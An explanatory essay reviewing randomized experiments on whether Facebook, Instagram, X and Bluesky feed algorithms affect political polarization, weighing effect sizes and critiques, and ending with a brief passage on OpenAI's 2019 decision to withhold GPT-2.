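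By 2023 the belief that algorithms foster polarization was "rooted in the public consciousness", according to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (GWU IDDP, 2023), a research summary from an institute at George Washington University. But critics rarely said how much polarization they meant. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) used for comparison an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. If feed algorithms drive polarization, they ought to explain a good part of that growth.

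Surveys show that heavy users of social media are more polarised, but, as *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* points out, this may only mean that partisans like social media. Testing whether feeds cause polarisation requires an experiment that assigns them to users at random.

### Paying people to leave Facebook in 2018

The economists Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow ran the first large experiment of this kind. They showed recruitment ads to 1.9 million Facebook users, enrolled 2,897, and paid a random group of them to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. They reported in 2020 that leaving Facebook lowered an index of political polarisation by 0.16 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.24. Polarisation of views on policy issues fell by 0.10 standard deviations.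 Affective polarisation fell by 0.06, too little to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size.

This is the best experimental evidence for the critics, but it is weaker than the headline figure makes it look. The index combined people's attitudes with how much partisan news they had seen, which naturally falls when they leave Facebook. Deactivating an account also removes friends, groups and advertisements along with the ranking, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. Testing the ranking alone required Facebook to change people's feeds.

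### The experiments with Meta in 2020

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to experiments on users' feeds during the 2020 US presidential election. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led a team of 17 academics who worked with Meta's researchers. Meta paid the research costs and could reject a design on legal, privacy or practical grounds. The academics registered their analysis plans before they had the data. They had the final say over the text, and Meta could not block publication.

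Five of the resulting experiments tested polarization. The participants in the table include the control groups, and negative numbers mean less polarization.

| Change | Participants | Duration | Effect on affective polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | About 23,000 on Facebook, 21,000 on Instagram | 3 months | No significant change |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | 3 months | No significant change |
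| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | 3 months | Within 0.03 of zero, with effects of 0.12 or more ruled out |
| No political ads | 36,906 on Facebook, 25,925 on Instagram | 6 weeks | No detectable change |
| Account deactivated | 19,857 on Facebook, 15,585 on Instagram | 6 weeks, against 1 week for controls | Facebook −0.031 (−0.062 to −0.000), Instagram −0.030 (−0.064 to 0.003) |

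The chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, was the remedy Haugen recommended a year later. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. They had predicted that this would reduce both affective and issue polarization.

The chronological feed changed what people saw on Facebook. Uncivil posts, which had made up about 3.2% of the feed, fell by 43%, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). Posts from like-minded sources made up 48.1% of the feed, compared with 53.7% in the ranked feed. Critics would have expected both changes. But posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8%, from a base of 2.6%, so the ranking had apparently been limiting them. People also spent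 about a fifth less time on Facebook than those who kept the ranked feed. After three months, neither their attitudes towards the other party nor their views on issues had changed significantly. The sample was about as large as in the like-minded experiment, so the estimates were probably about as precise.

Removing reshared posts more than halved the political news in people's feeds and cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. Polarization again did not change significantly, but participants knew less about recent news. Andrew Guess explained in Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) that this was because people reshare more content from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

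The experiment on like-minded sources came closest to testing Pariser's original worry. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) had Facebook push down every post from friends, pages and groups that shared the participant's politics, as far as possible without leaving some feeds nearly empty. On a typical day, the average participant in the treatment group saw 92 such posts, compared with 143 in the control group. Most of the replacements came from politically neutral sources, and only some from the other side. Participants also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

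The researchers measured eight kinds of attitude after the election, and none changed significantly. Seven estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The eighth, for how consistently people favoured their own side's candidates, was 0.056 standard deviations in the partisan direction, the opposite of what the forecast implies. They also looked for effects in particular groups, such as people with strong views or little knowledge of politics, and none of the 272 estimates was significant.

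A likely reason is that politics takes up little of the feed. For the median American user in mid-2020, 6.9% of the posts seen on Facebook were about politics and 6.7% were news. Many of the 51 like-minded posts that disappeared each day were probably about everyday topics such as children, pets and meals.

In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, many of the same researchers removed political ads for the six weeks before the election. They detected no effect on polarization, political knowledge, turnout or views of the candidates. Most presidential ads had gone to each party's own supporters, and the most common type asked for money, so removing the ads took away little persuasion.

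The finding of "no detectable effect" on votes is compatible with Facebook ads being excellent value for a campaign, because the margins of error were still wide. The upper limit was 30 net votes for every $1,000 of additional advertising, according to a research brief from the Cato Institute, while earlier research estimated that television ads gain about 6 votes per $1,000.

### Leaving Facebook before the 2020 election

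Allcott and Gentzkow repeated their deactivation experiment, and the Facebook sample alone was almost seven times as large as the original sample. Meta invited people who used Facebook or Instagram for more than 15 minutes a day. A random 27% received $150 to stay off for the six weeks before the election, and the rest received $25 to stay off for one week, so the comparison covers the remaining five weeks. On a typical day, 15–20% of the six-week group logged in anyway, and the researchers adjusted their estimates for this.

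Affective polarization fell slightly, by 0.031 standard deviations among Facebook users and 0.030 among Instagram users. The confidence interval for Facebook, −0.062 to −0.000, barely excludes zero. The team had set a stricter significance threshold in advance because it was testing several outcomes, and the Facebook result did not meet it. Polarization over issues did not change significantly, and the researchers could rule out an effect of 0.04 standard deviations in either direction. This conflicts with the drop of 0.10 in 2018. Allcott and colleagues suggested that the results might differ because a presidential campaign surrounds people with politics whether or not they are on Facebook, or because the two surveys asked about different issues.

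The Facebook interval shows how much a null result can settle. It rules out the possibility that five weeks away from Facebook reduced affective polarization by 0.1 standard deviations or more. It leaves open any reduction up to 0.062, which would be about 1.4 degrees on a feeling thermometer with a standard deviation of 23 degrees. Dividing by the yearly trend puts these numbers in context:

0.031 / 0.021 ≈ 1.5 years of growth
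0.062 / 0.021 ≈ 3 years of growth

The best estimate is that leaving Facebook for five weeks undid about a year and a half of the national rise in polarization, though it could have undone anywhere from nothing to three years. That is not negligible for five weeks, but it is only about 4% of the whole rise from 1978 to 2020 (roughly 0.88 standard deviations), or 7% at the upper limit. On this evidence, one could reasonably call Facebook a small contributor to the rise, but not the main one.

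The researchers also tested whether leaving Facebook changed how people voted, which is relevant to the claim that Facebook elected Trump. It lowered Trump's share of the two-party vote among participants by an estimated 1.16 percentage points, enough that it could decide a close election. But the result narrowly missed the team's threshold for statistical significance, participants' opinions of Trump barely changed, and the sample consisted of people willing to give up Facebook for $150. The result also cannot show what happened in 2016, when the candidates, the campaigns and the feed were different.

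### The emergency changes of November 2020

The most serious challenge to the Meta studies is that Meta temporarily changed how it ranked the control group's feed after the election, to limit false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, counted 63 of these changes, which staff called "break-glass" measures, during the chronological feed experiment. Guess and colleagues had not reported them.

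Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Meta's data to track views of news from more than a thousand outlets. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, the share of those views that went to untrustworthy news was about 24% lower than usual. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, so a little over half of it fell within that period. During those weeks, it compared the chronological feed with a version of Facebook that had less untrustworthy news than usual.

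A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Guess and colleagues had found 1.69 times as much untrustworthy content in the chronological feed as in the ranked one. If the emergency changes had lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, the ratio to a normal ranked feed would be 1.69 × 0.76, or about 1.28. The chronological feed would still have been worse, but by 28% instead of 69%. (The two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, and the emergency measures may have affected the chronological feed too, so this is only an indication.)

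Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Their critics replied, in effect, that readers could not apply this caveat without knowing that Meta had changed the system halfway through the experiment. The editors of *Science* agreed that the point needed more prominence, and in September 2024 they published the criticism with an editorial adding a caveat to the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

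Bagchi and colleagues are right about the content of the feed. Their case is weaker on polarization, because they measured how much untrustworthy news people saw, not people's attitudes. The emergency changes had little effect on the deactivation experiment, whose participants returned to Facebook the day after the election, or on the ads experiment, which ended on election day. They affected the three ranking experiments, whose participants answered the attitude surveys after the election. Those experiments can't show what Facebook's usual ranking would have done in those weeks.

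The episode also shows a weakness in any study that depends on a company's cooperation. Meta did not have to register changes to its algorithm, although the academics had to register their plans in advance. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor whom the project appointed to observe it, called the studies rigorous and transparent but said that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence" of the researchers. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes both judgements.

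### Slow effects

Many critics thought three months was too short. AlgorithmWatch's *Op-Ed on questionable Meta study* called it unsurprising that people did not report large changes in attitudes in that time, and contrasted these self-reports with records of what users did. The objection to self-reports is not very strong, because asking people is the obvious way to find out how they feel about a party. The researchers also used records where they existed. In the deactivation study, they checked turnout against state voting records and found that deactivation had an effect close to zero.

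The objection about time is much stronger. Suppose that Facebook had caused the entire yearly rise in affective polarization, at a steady pace. Five weeks of Facebook would then add

0.021 × 5/52 ≈ 0.002 standard deviations

The interval in the deactivation study extends 0.031 on either side of the estimate. Narrowing that to 0.002 would take more than 200 times as many participants, or between 4 and 5 million people. The experiment could therefore have missed a slow effect even if the critics were right. Attitudes that people had formed over ten years of using Facebook also would not necessarily fade in five weeks without it.

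The researchers mostly conceded this. Stroud and Tucker said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same, and mentioned the length of the experiments and the years people had already spent on the platforms as possible reasons. Nyhan and colleagues wrote that their design could not capture effects that build up over years. They also noted that the results were no different for people who had joined Facebook more recently, which is some evidence against the idea that long use had fixed people's attitudes, though few Americans in 2020 were new to social media.

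The researchers also raised the possibility that seeing fewer like-minded posts might not reduce polarization as much as seeing more would increase it. They had tested only a reduction, for ethical reasons. A later experiment on X found that switching on a feed algorithm could change some political attitudes.

Affective polarization was already rising in 1978, 26 years before Facebook opened. Feed ranking therefore cannot have started the rise, though it may have sustained or accelerated it.

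### Effects on people who never see the feed

Another objection is that even a ten-year experiment could not detect an effect that is the same in the treatment and control groups, because it measures only the difference between them. For example, the editor of a local newspaper might notice that her angriest headlines do best on Facebook and begin to write more of them. Her readers might then come to dislike the other party more, including those who have never had an account and those in the experiment, whichever feed they have.

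In a simple model, a person's polarization depends on their own feed and on everybody else's:

polarization = baseline + a × (1 if own feed is ranked, otherwise 0) + b × (share of other people with ranked feeds)

Randomising a few thousand people changes only their own feeds. The share of other people with ranked feeds stays close to 100% for both groups, so the b term cancels and the experiment measures only a. The critics' claim about society concerns a + b. If a is zero and b is large, every experiment in the table would find no effect, and the critics would still be right.

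*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues on these grounds that reviews of the evidence give randomised trials too much weight, and recommends combining trials with observational data, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do. Iyer notes that participants with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. The researchers who ran the 2020 experiments recognised the problem too. Allcott and colleagues warned that shutting Facebook down for everyone could also change what news outlets cover.

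The logic is sound, but the argument only shows that b is unknown, and nobody has shown that b is large. No result from an experiment on individuals could refute the argument, so it needs independent evidence before it can count in favour of a forecast. That evidence would have to come from comparing whole communities, such as towns or countries that got a ranked feed at different times.

### Verdict on the polarization forecast

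Experiments do not support the forecast that engagement ranking drives political polarisation, at least as an effect on individual users over weeks or months, which is the form that can be tested. Ranking changed what people saw and made Facebook less civil. But experiments with tens of thousands of people, some precise enough to detect effects of a few hundredths of a standard deviation, found no significant change in affective polarisation when people got a different feed. The 2018 experiment and the estimates from 2020 suggest that using Facebook may make people slightly more polarised. That is a much smaller claim than critics made between 2016 and 2021, and it concerns use of the platform rather than ranking.

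Researchers cannot yet use this evidence to test the claim that ranked feeds polarised society slowly, or by changing what politicians and journalists produce. The emergency measures also leave some doubt about the effects of Facebook's normal ranking. Researchers could remove that doubt by repeating the three feed experiments in an ordinary year, with Meta committed to disclosing every change it makes to the algorithm.

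## Feed experiments run without the platforms' help, 2023 to 2026

Repeating the Meta experiments would require Meta's agreement, but since 2023 several groups of researchers have found ways to change people's feeds without asking a platform. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) gave them good reason to study Twitter. It compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological baseline and found that the ranking showed people more emotional posts that were hostile to the other political side. Users said that these posts made them feel worse about that side, and they did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking picked for them. These reactions may not last, so to find out whether the ranking changes attitudes, researchers have to alter the feed and then survey the people who used it.

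The simplest way to run a feed experiment without a platform's help is to use a setting the platform already offers. In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) had a "Following" tab, which showed posts from followed accounts in chronological order, and a "For you" tab, where X's algorithm chose and ordered the posts. Researchers could pay people to stay on one tab. This method tests X's actual ranking, but only against the alternative X provides.

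A browser extension, a small program that a volunteer adds to Chrome or a similar browser, lets researchers test rankings that no platform offers. When the volunteer opens X, the extension intercepts the posts arriving from X's server and sends them to the researchers' server. Software there scores and reorders the posts, and the extension displays the result within a few seconds. But extensions do not work in phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling.

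Researchers can build the whole feed ranking themselves, without such workarounds, on Bluesky, a smaller network that resembles Twitter. Bluesky publishes every public post in a live stream and lets anyone create a feed for other users.

Even during an independent experiment, X can change its algorithm without the researchers' knowledge. The emergency measures that Bagchi and colleagues examined at Meta show that such a change can alter what a study measures. Outside researchers also see less of what participants do, and often have to rely on what participants report.

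### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to one of X's two tabs. The survey company YouGov recruited the participants in July 2023, all of them Americans who used X at least several times a month. The researchers paid $2.50 to those who kept to their assigned tab and answered a second survey about seven weeks later. In all, 4,965 people completed the study.

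When they joined the study, 3,759 participants (about 76%) were using the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and 1,206 (about 24%) were using the chronological feed. About half of each group switched to the other feed, so the study contains two experiments. The table compares those who switched with those who kept their original feed. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if switching had no effect.

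| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Priority for issues that Republicans stress, such as inflation, immigration and crime | +4.7 points (p = 0.023) | +0.9 points (p = 0.40) |
| Belief that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | +5.5 points (p = 0.022) | −1.0 points (p = 0.45) |
| No positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points (p = 0.009) | −0.8 points (p = 0.61) |
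| All political opinions combined (standard deviations) | +0.12 (p = 0.004) | +0.02 (p = 0.45) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization combined (standard deviations) | 0.00 (p = 0.82) | 0.00 (p = 0.88) |

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right, but switching it off did not move them back. The two effects do seem to differ, though one being significant and the other not would not prove that by itself. The confidence interval for switching off, calculated from its p-value, runs from about −0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations for the combined opinions, which excludes the leftward move of 0.12 needed to cancel the effect of switching on.

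Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. Several hundred participants ran an extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each tab. News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one, while political activists wrote 22% and 27% respectively. The algorithm made conservative posts about 20% more common and liberal posts about 3%. Some people new to the algorithm then began to follow the conservative activists it showed them.

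The chronological tab also shows posts from followed accounts, so someone who follows a talk-show host suggested by the algorithm will keep seeing the host's posts after switching back to that tab. By the end of the study, the chronological tabs of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had left it off. If something similar happened on Facebook, the Meta experiments came too late to detect it, because ranking had already had years to influence whom people followed, and three months without ranking would not undo that.

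The evidence that new follows changed people's opinions is weaker than the evidence that opinions changed. Of the people who started on the chronological feed, only 556 let the researchers see whom they followed. About 12% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed a conservative account, compared with 8% of those who did not, a difference of roughly ten people. The changes in opinion were larger, so new follows probably explain only part of them.

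A more basic doubt is whether the two groups were comparable. The people who started on the chronological feed had gone out of their way to avoid the algorithm, and they were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news than the rest. The researchers got the same results after reweighting the data to make the groups alike on such traits. But people who dislike being steered may also react differently to an algorithm, and survey questions might not capture that. The researchers acknowledge that this could account for some of the asymmetry.

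Several of the individual results have p-values near 0.02, and a study that asks many questions will produce a few such results by chance. The combined measure, with a p-value of 0.004, is better evidence because it rules out picking only the most striking answers. But the finding about switching on comes from about 1,200 people on one platform in one summer and needs to be replicated.

These results also differ from what critics had forecast. Pariser expected algorithms to hide opposing political views, but for Democrats the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3%. Democrats' opinions hardly moved. The change in opinion came mostly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure. If that pattern is real, the algorithm widened the gap between the parties on some issues without making their supporters like each other less.

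The direction of the change is also specific to X. An earlier study, which Gauthier and colleagues cite, found that Twitter's algorithm had favoured right-wing content since its introduction in 2016, well before Elon Musk bought the company. Another platform's ranking might favour the left or neither side.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only one aspect of the feed. They reasoned that a chronological feed is an imprecise intervention because it changes everything at once, harmless posts as well as hostile ones. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

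The researchers started from a list of eight attitudes that earlier research had identified as threats to democracy, including animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties and biased judgement of political facts. They used a language model to count how many of the eight each political post in a participant's feed expressed, and classed posts with at least four as hostile. Before the experiment changed the feeds, about a third of the political posts that participants saw were hostile, and these made up 10.6% of all posts.

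The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 X users. The extension left every feed unchanged for the first three days. It then pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some of the 727 people in one experiment, which cut the number they saw by 91%. For some of the 529 people in the other, it added hostile posts that matched their politics, taken from other participants' feeds, which raised the number they saw by 23%. The researchers compared each group with people whose feeds kept X's ranking.

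People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer. Those who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 4.79. Republicans and Democrats reacted alike. Each result is barely significant (p = 0.035 and 0.036), but the two experiments used different participants. If hostile posts had no effect, the chance that both experiments would give results this strong in the predicted directions is about 1 in 3,000. Most participants (74%) noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

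Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile by the study's standard. Based on those averages, one group saw about 15 fewer hostile posts a day and the other about four more, yet the measured effects were almost the same size. The added posts may have had more influence because they suited the reader's politics. The true effects may also differ a good deal, since both confidence intervals are wide.

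Nobody knows how long the effect lasts, since the researchers asked participants about the other party the day after the experiment ended. Anger and sadness changed by about 4 or 5 points on a 100-point scale while people were scrolling, but those effects were no longer significant in the final survey. Politics also made up 32% of the posts participants saw, compared with about 7% for the median Facebook user in the Meta data.

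In an exploratory analysis, political posts attracted more likes and shares than other posts, but hostile political posts did no better than moderate ones. This complicates the critics' account of why feeds become hostile, because ranking by engagement may increase hostility mainly by showing people more politics.

### Three feeds built for Bluesky

An extension can only rearrange or add to what a platform has sent. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) built three complete feeds on Bluesky and randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of them for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. Of the 2,000, 1,475 completed the study.

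One feed was chronological, and another imitated X and Facebook by ranking posts by predicted engagement. The researchers designed a third, called "diversified extremity", to limit the influence of the loudest users. It lowered the rank of anyone who posted more than five times in 24 hours (roughly the most active 1%), penalised toxic posts and promoted constructive ones.

The engagement feed amplified the kinds of content critics had predicted. It contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more afterwards, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the university's business school, puts the increase in political posts after the election at 57%. The researchers'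 own feed showed fewer toxic posts than the engagement feed. Kellogg Insight presents this as a side effect of quietening extreme users, but the study's supplement shows that the feed penalised toxic posts directly, so the reduction is unsurprising.

The effects on people's beliefs about others were mixed. Users of the engagement feed thought that people in their network disliked the other party more, especially after the election. But before the election they also thought that toxic posts were rarer than users of the chronological feed did, by 3.8 percentage points, although their own feed contained more of them. They believed that other users were less accepting of toxic posts, by 5.2 points on a 100-point scale. William Brady, who led the study, suggested to Kellogg Insight that toxic posts start fights, and that readers take the fighting as a sign of disapproval. (The university's press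 release quotes him as saying the reverse, but the supplement agrees with the magazine.)

These shifts are small compared with the mistakes people made regardless of which feed they had. About 6% of Bluesky posts were toxic, but even users of the chronological feed overestimated that share by about 30 percentage points.

The participants' positions on six political issues, including abortion and gun control, did not become more extreme. Before the election, the difference between the engagement and chronological feeds was 0.46 points on a 100-point scale (confidence interval −0.84 to 1.77). Users of the engagement feed did not interact more with toxic posts either.

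The study is good evidence that ranking by engagement alone fills a feed with outrage. It is weaker evidence about commercial platforms, because the researchers wrote the engagement ranking themselves and Bluesky's users lean left. X and Facebook combine predicted engagement with many other signals, and in 2020 Facebook's ranking limited content from untrustworthy sources.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

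*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest and longest of these independent experiments, which tested five feed rankings. Expert judges chose three from a competition for designs that might reduce conflict, and the organisers added two of their own. A browser extension changed people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. The study ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 people, of whom 2,729 kept the platforms' own rankings.

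| Ranking | What it did | Effect on affective polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones where liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
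| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |
| All five together | | −0.027 |

All five estimates pointed towards less polarization, and the combined result was significant at the 5% level, but the study could not establish which ranking worked best. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees. Some of that came from people rating their own party less warmly, which not everyone would consider an improvement.

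With the new rankings, people spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. They reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, but their trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. Empathy for the other party and support for partisan violence did not change significantly. Neither did knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds contained extra news.

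About 17,000 people installed the extension, but only 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 answered the final survey. People left at similar rates whichever ranking they had, so the comparison between groups is probably fair, but those who stayed may not be typical. The researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance. If those outcomes were independent, chance alone would give at least one significant result about 40% of the time. Three were significant, which is harder to attribute to chance, but the polarization result on its own is modest evidence.

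Jonathan Stray, who led the project, called the effect of 0.03 standard deviations "a small change" in Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. He expects a larger effect if a platform adopts such a ranking, for three reasons. The ranking would also reach people's phones. Less polarised people share less polarising material, so their friends' feeds would improve too. Politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently. The first reason is hard to dispute, since the extension changed only part of what participants saw. The other two are reasonable guesses, but they concern effects on people outside an experiment, and no study of individuals can measure those effects.

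The experiment does not establish Stray's further claim that the effects of an algorithmic change are "permanent, and potentially compounding". The final survey took place while the altered feeds were still running, so it shows that the effect can last through several months of use, but not what happens after the ranking returns to normal.

### What "three years of polarization" means

Expressing the effects in standard deviations makes the experiments easier to compare. The feeling thermometer has a standard deviation of about 23 degrees, so a change of 2.11 degrees equals about 0.09 standard deviations. Researchers often convert such effects into years of the national trend. The table gives both the researchers' own conversion and one that divides the effect by 0.021 standard deviations a year, the rate Allcott and colleagues used in their study of leaving Facebook.

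| Change to the feed | Effect on affective polarization (standard deviations) | Years, as the researchers convert it | Years, at 0.021 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts for a week (Piccardi and colleagues) | −0.09 | 3 | 4.4 |
| More hostile posts for a week (Piccardi and colleagues) | +0.11 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| Five new rankings, six-month study (Stray and colleagues) | −0.027 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
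| X's algorithm switched on for seven weeks (Gauthier and colleagues) | 0.00, give or take 0.04 | None given | About 0 |
| X's algorithm switched off for seven weeks (Gauthier and colleagues) | 0.00, give or take 0.03 | None given | About 0 |

The margins for X are rough because they come from the published p-values. The outcomes also differ slightly between studies. Piccardi and colleagues asked only about the other party, while Stray and colleagues also asked people to rate their own party and say how comfortable they were having friends on each side. Gauthier and colleagues included partisanship in their measure. Brady and colleagues' study is not in the table because its main results concern the content of feeds and people's beliefs about others.

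The conversion into years varies with the measure and benchmark used. Stray and colleagues divided 1.5 degrees by a national rise of 0.6 degrees a year and got two and a half years. Their full index, measured against the other benchmark, gives about half that. By the researchers' own conversions, a week without hostile posts has only a slightly larger effect than the five new rankings, but in standard deviations its effect is more than three times as large.

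Even a precise conversion would describe only the size of the change. "Three years of polarization" means that the ratings moved as far as the national average moves in three years, not that hostile posts on X caused three years of the national rise. Similarly, if the average adult gains half a kilogram a year, someone who loses a kilogram after a week without bread has reversed two years of average weight gain. This does not show that bread caused the gain, that the kilogram will stay off, or that ten weeks without bread would reverse twenty years of gain.

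Polarisation rose by about 0.88 standard deviations from 1978 to 2020. The reduction in hostile posts had an effect about a tenth as large as that rise, and the five rankings had an effect about 3% as large. The effect of the rankings is close to what Allcott and colleagues found when people left Facebook for five weeks. It is also close to the result of an older Facebook experiment cited by Stray and colleagues, in which people subscribed to news outlets from the other side and became less polarised by about 0.03 standard deviations. Several methods therefore give effects of a few hundredths of a standard deviation, though the extreme reduction in hostile posts on X had a somewhat larger effect.

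### From a changed feed to a polarised country

Piccardi and colleagues showed that ranking can change how people feel about their political opponents. The critics' forecast that the rankings in use had polarised the country depends on four conditions: the rankings must show people more hostile posts than they would otherwise see, those posts must make people more hostile, the effect must last or build up, and it must reach enough people to move the population average. Milli and colleagues found evidence for the first condition on Twitter, and Piccardi and colleagues found evidence for the second over a week. The third and fourth remain open questions.

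A rough calculation suggests why tests of real rankings keep finding no effect on affective polarization. Suppose that X's ranking amplifies hostile posts by 37% to 80%, the amounts by which the engagement feed on Bluesky amplified outrage and politics. Removing it would then remove between 27% and 44% of hostile posts, not the 91% that Piccardi and colleagues took away. If the effect is proportional to the number of posts, the other party's rating should rise by

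2.11 × 0.27/0.91 ≈ 0.6 degrees
2.11 × 0.44/0.91 ≈ 1.0 degrees

or about 0.03 to 0.04 standard deviations. That is around the smallest effect that the experiments on X and Facebook could have detected. The assumption of proportionality is shaky, since four added posts did as much as fifteen removed ones. But the calculation shows that a real effect of hostile posts and a null result for switching to a chronological feed can both be correct. On Facebook, where politics is a much smaller part of the feed, the expected effect would be smaller still.

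Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, argued that the public debate went beyond what the research supported. They rejected the claims that the average user sees a lot of problematic content, that algorithms are mostly to blame when people do see it, and that social media is one of the main causes of wider problems such as polarization. Most of the independent results appeared after their paper. The Bluesky study strengthens critics' case against algorithms, at least for outrage, but none of the four experiments shows that social media is a primary cause of polarization. Ceren Budak also helped design the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which is consistent with her argument because a change in ranking could reduce hostility a little even if ranking had done little to create it.

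### How far the earlier null results still hold

Gauthier and colleagues compared ranked and chronological feeds on another platform, without that platform's involvement, and found no effect on affective polarization, as Meta's study had on Facebook. This makes Meta's central null result more credible, because Meta's influence or its emergency measures are less likely to explain it.

Switching X's algorithm on for seven weeks did not increase affective polarization, so over that period there was no increase to undo. The account-following mechanism, which could explain why removing an algorithm fails to undo a change it made earlier, therefore does not support the critics on affective polarization. It is a serious objection to the Meta studies' findings on people's opinions about issues and events, because those studies only switched ranking off, for people who had used ranked feeds for years.

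X's algorithm moved political opinions by about 0.12 standard deviations, and changing the number of hostile posts moved feelings about the other party by about 0.1. The broader conclusion that some readers drew from the Meta studies, that feed algorithms do not affect political attitudes, is therefore wrong.

The forecast that engagement ranking drives national polarization therefore remains unsupported, but the evidence now supports the weaker claim that what a feed shows people can slightly change how they feel about their opponents. The most useful next test would be to switch ranking on for people who have never used it, on a platform other than X. This will be difficult on services where almost everyone has had a ranked feed from the start.

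## OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a fairly obscure research laboratory, warned that people might misuse its language model GPT-2 and decided to keep the full version private. GPT-2 could continue almost any passage a person gave it, whereas the earlier warnings about feeds concerned software that selects what other people have written. OpenAI was also predicting harm from its own product, while Pariser and Tufekci had criticised products made by others.

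GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word from all the words before it. To write an article, GPT-2 predicts a word, adds it to the text and repeats.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model beat the previous record on most of the standard language-modelling tests that OpenAI tried, without training on the tests' own material. It wrote reasonable text about half the time on topics that the web covers heavily, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but could do badly on technical subjects. It also repeated itself, changed the subject for no reason and sometimes described fires burning under water.

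### What OpenAI wrote and what the press reported

The announcement listed four ways people might misuse such models: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, mass-producing abusive or fake social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages (which trick people into giving away passwords or money). People already did all of these things, but OpenAI was concerned that software would make them cheaper. A Brookings article about later experiments with GPT-2 similarly argued that a propagandist would no longer need a large team of copywriters.

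OpenAI introduced its list of malicious uses with "We can also imagine" and gave no dates or probabilities. It described withholding the model as an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that some other researchers could build the same model. It aimed to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

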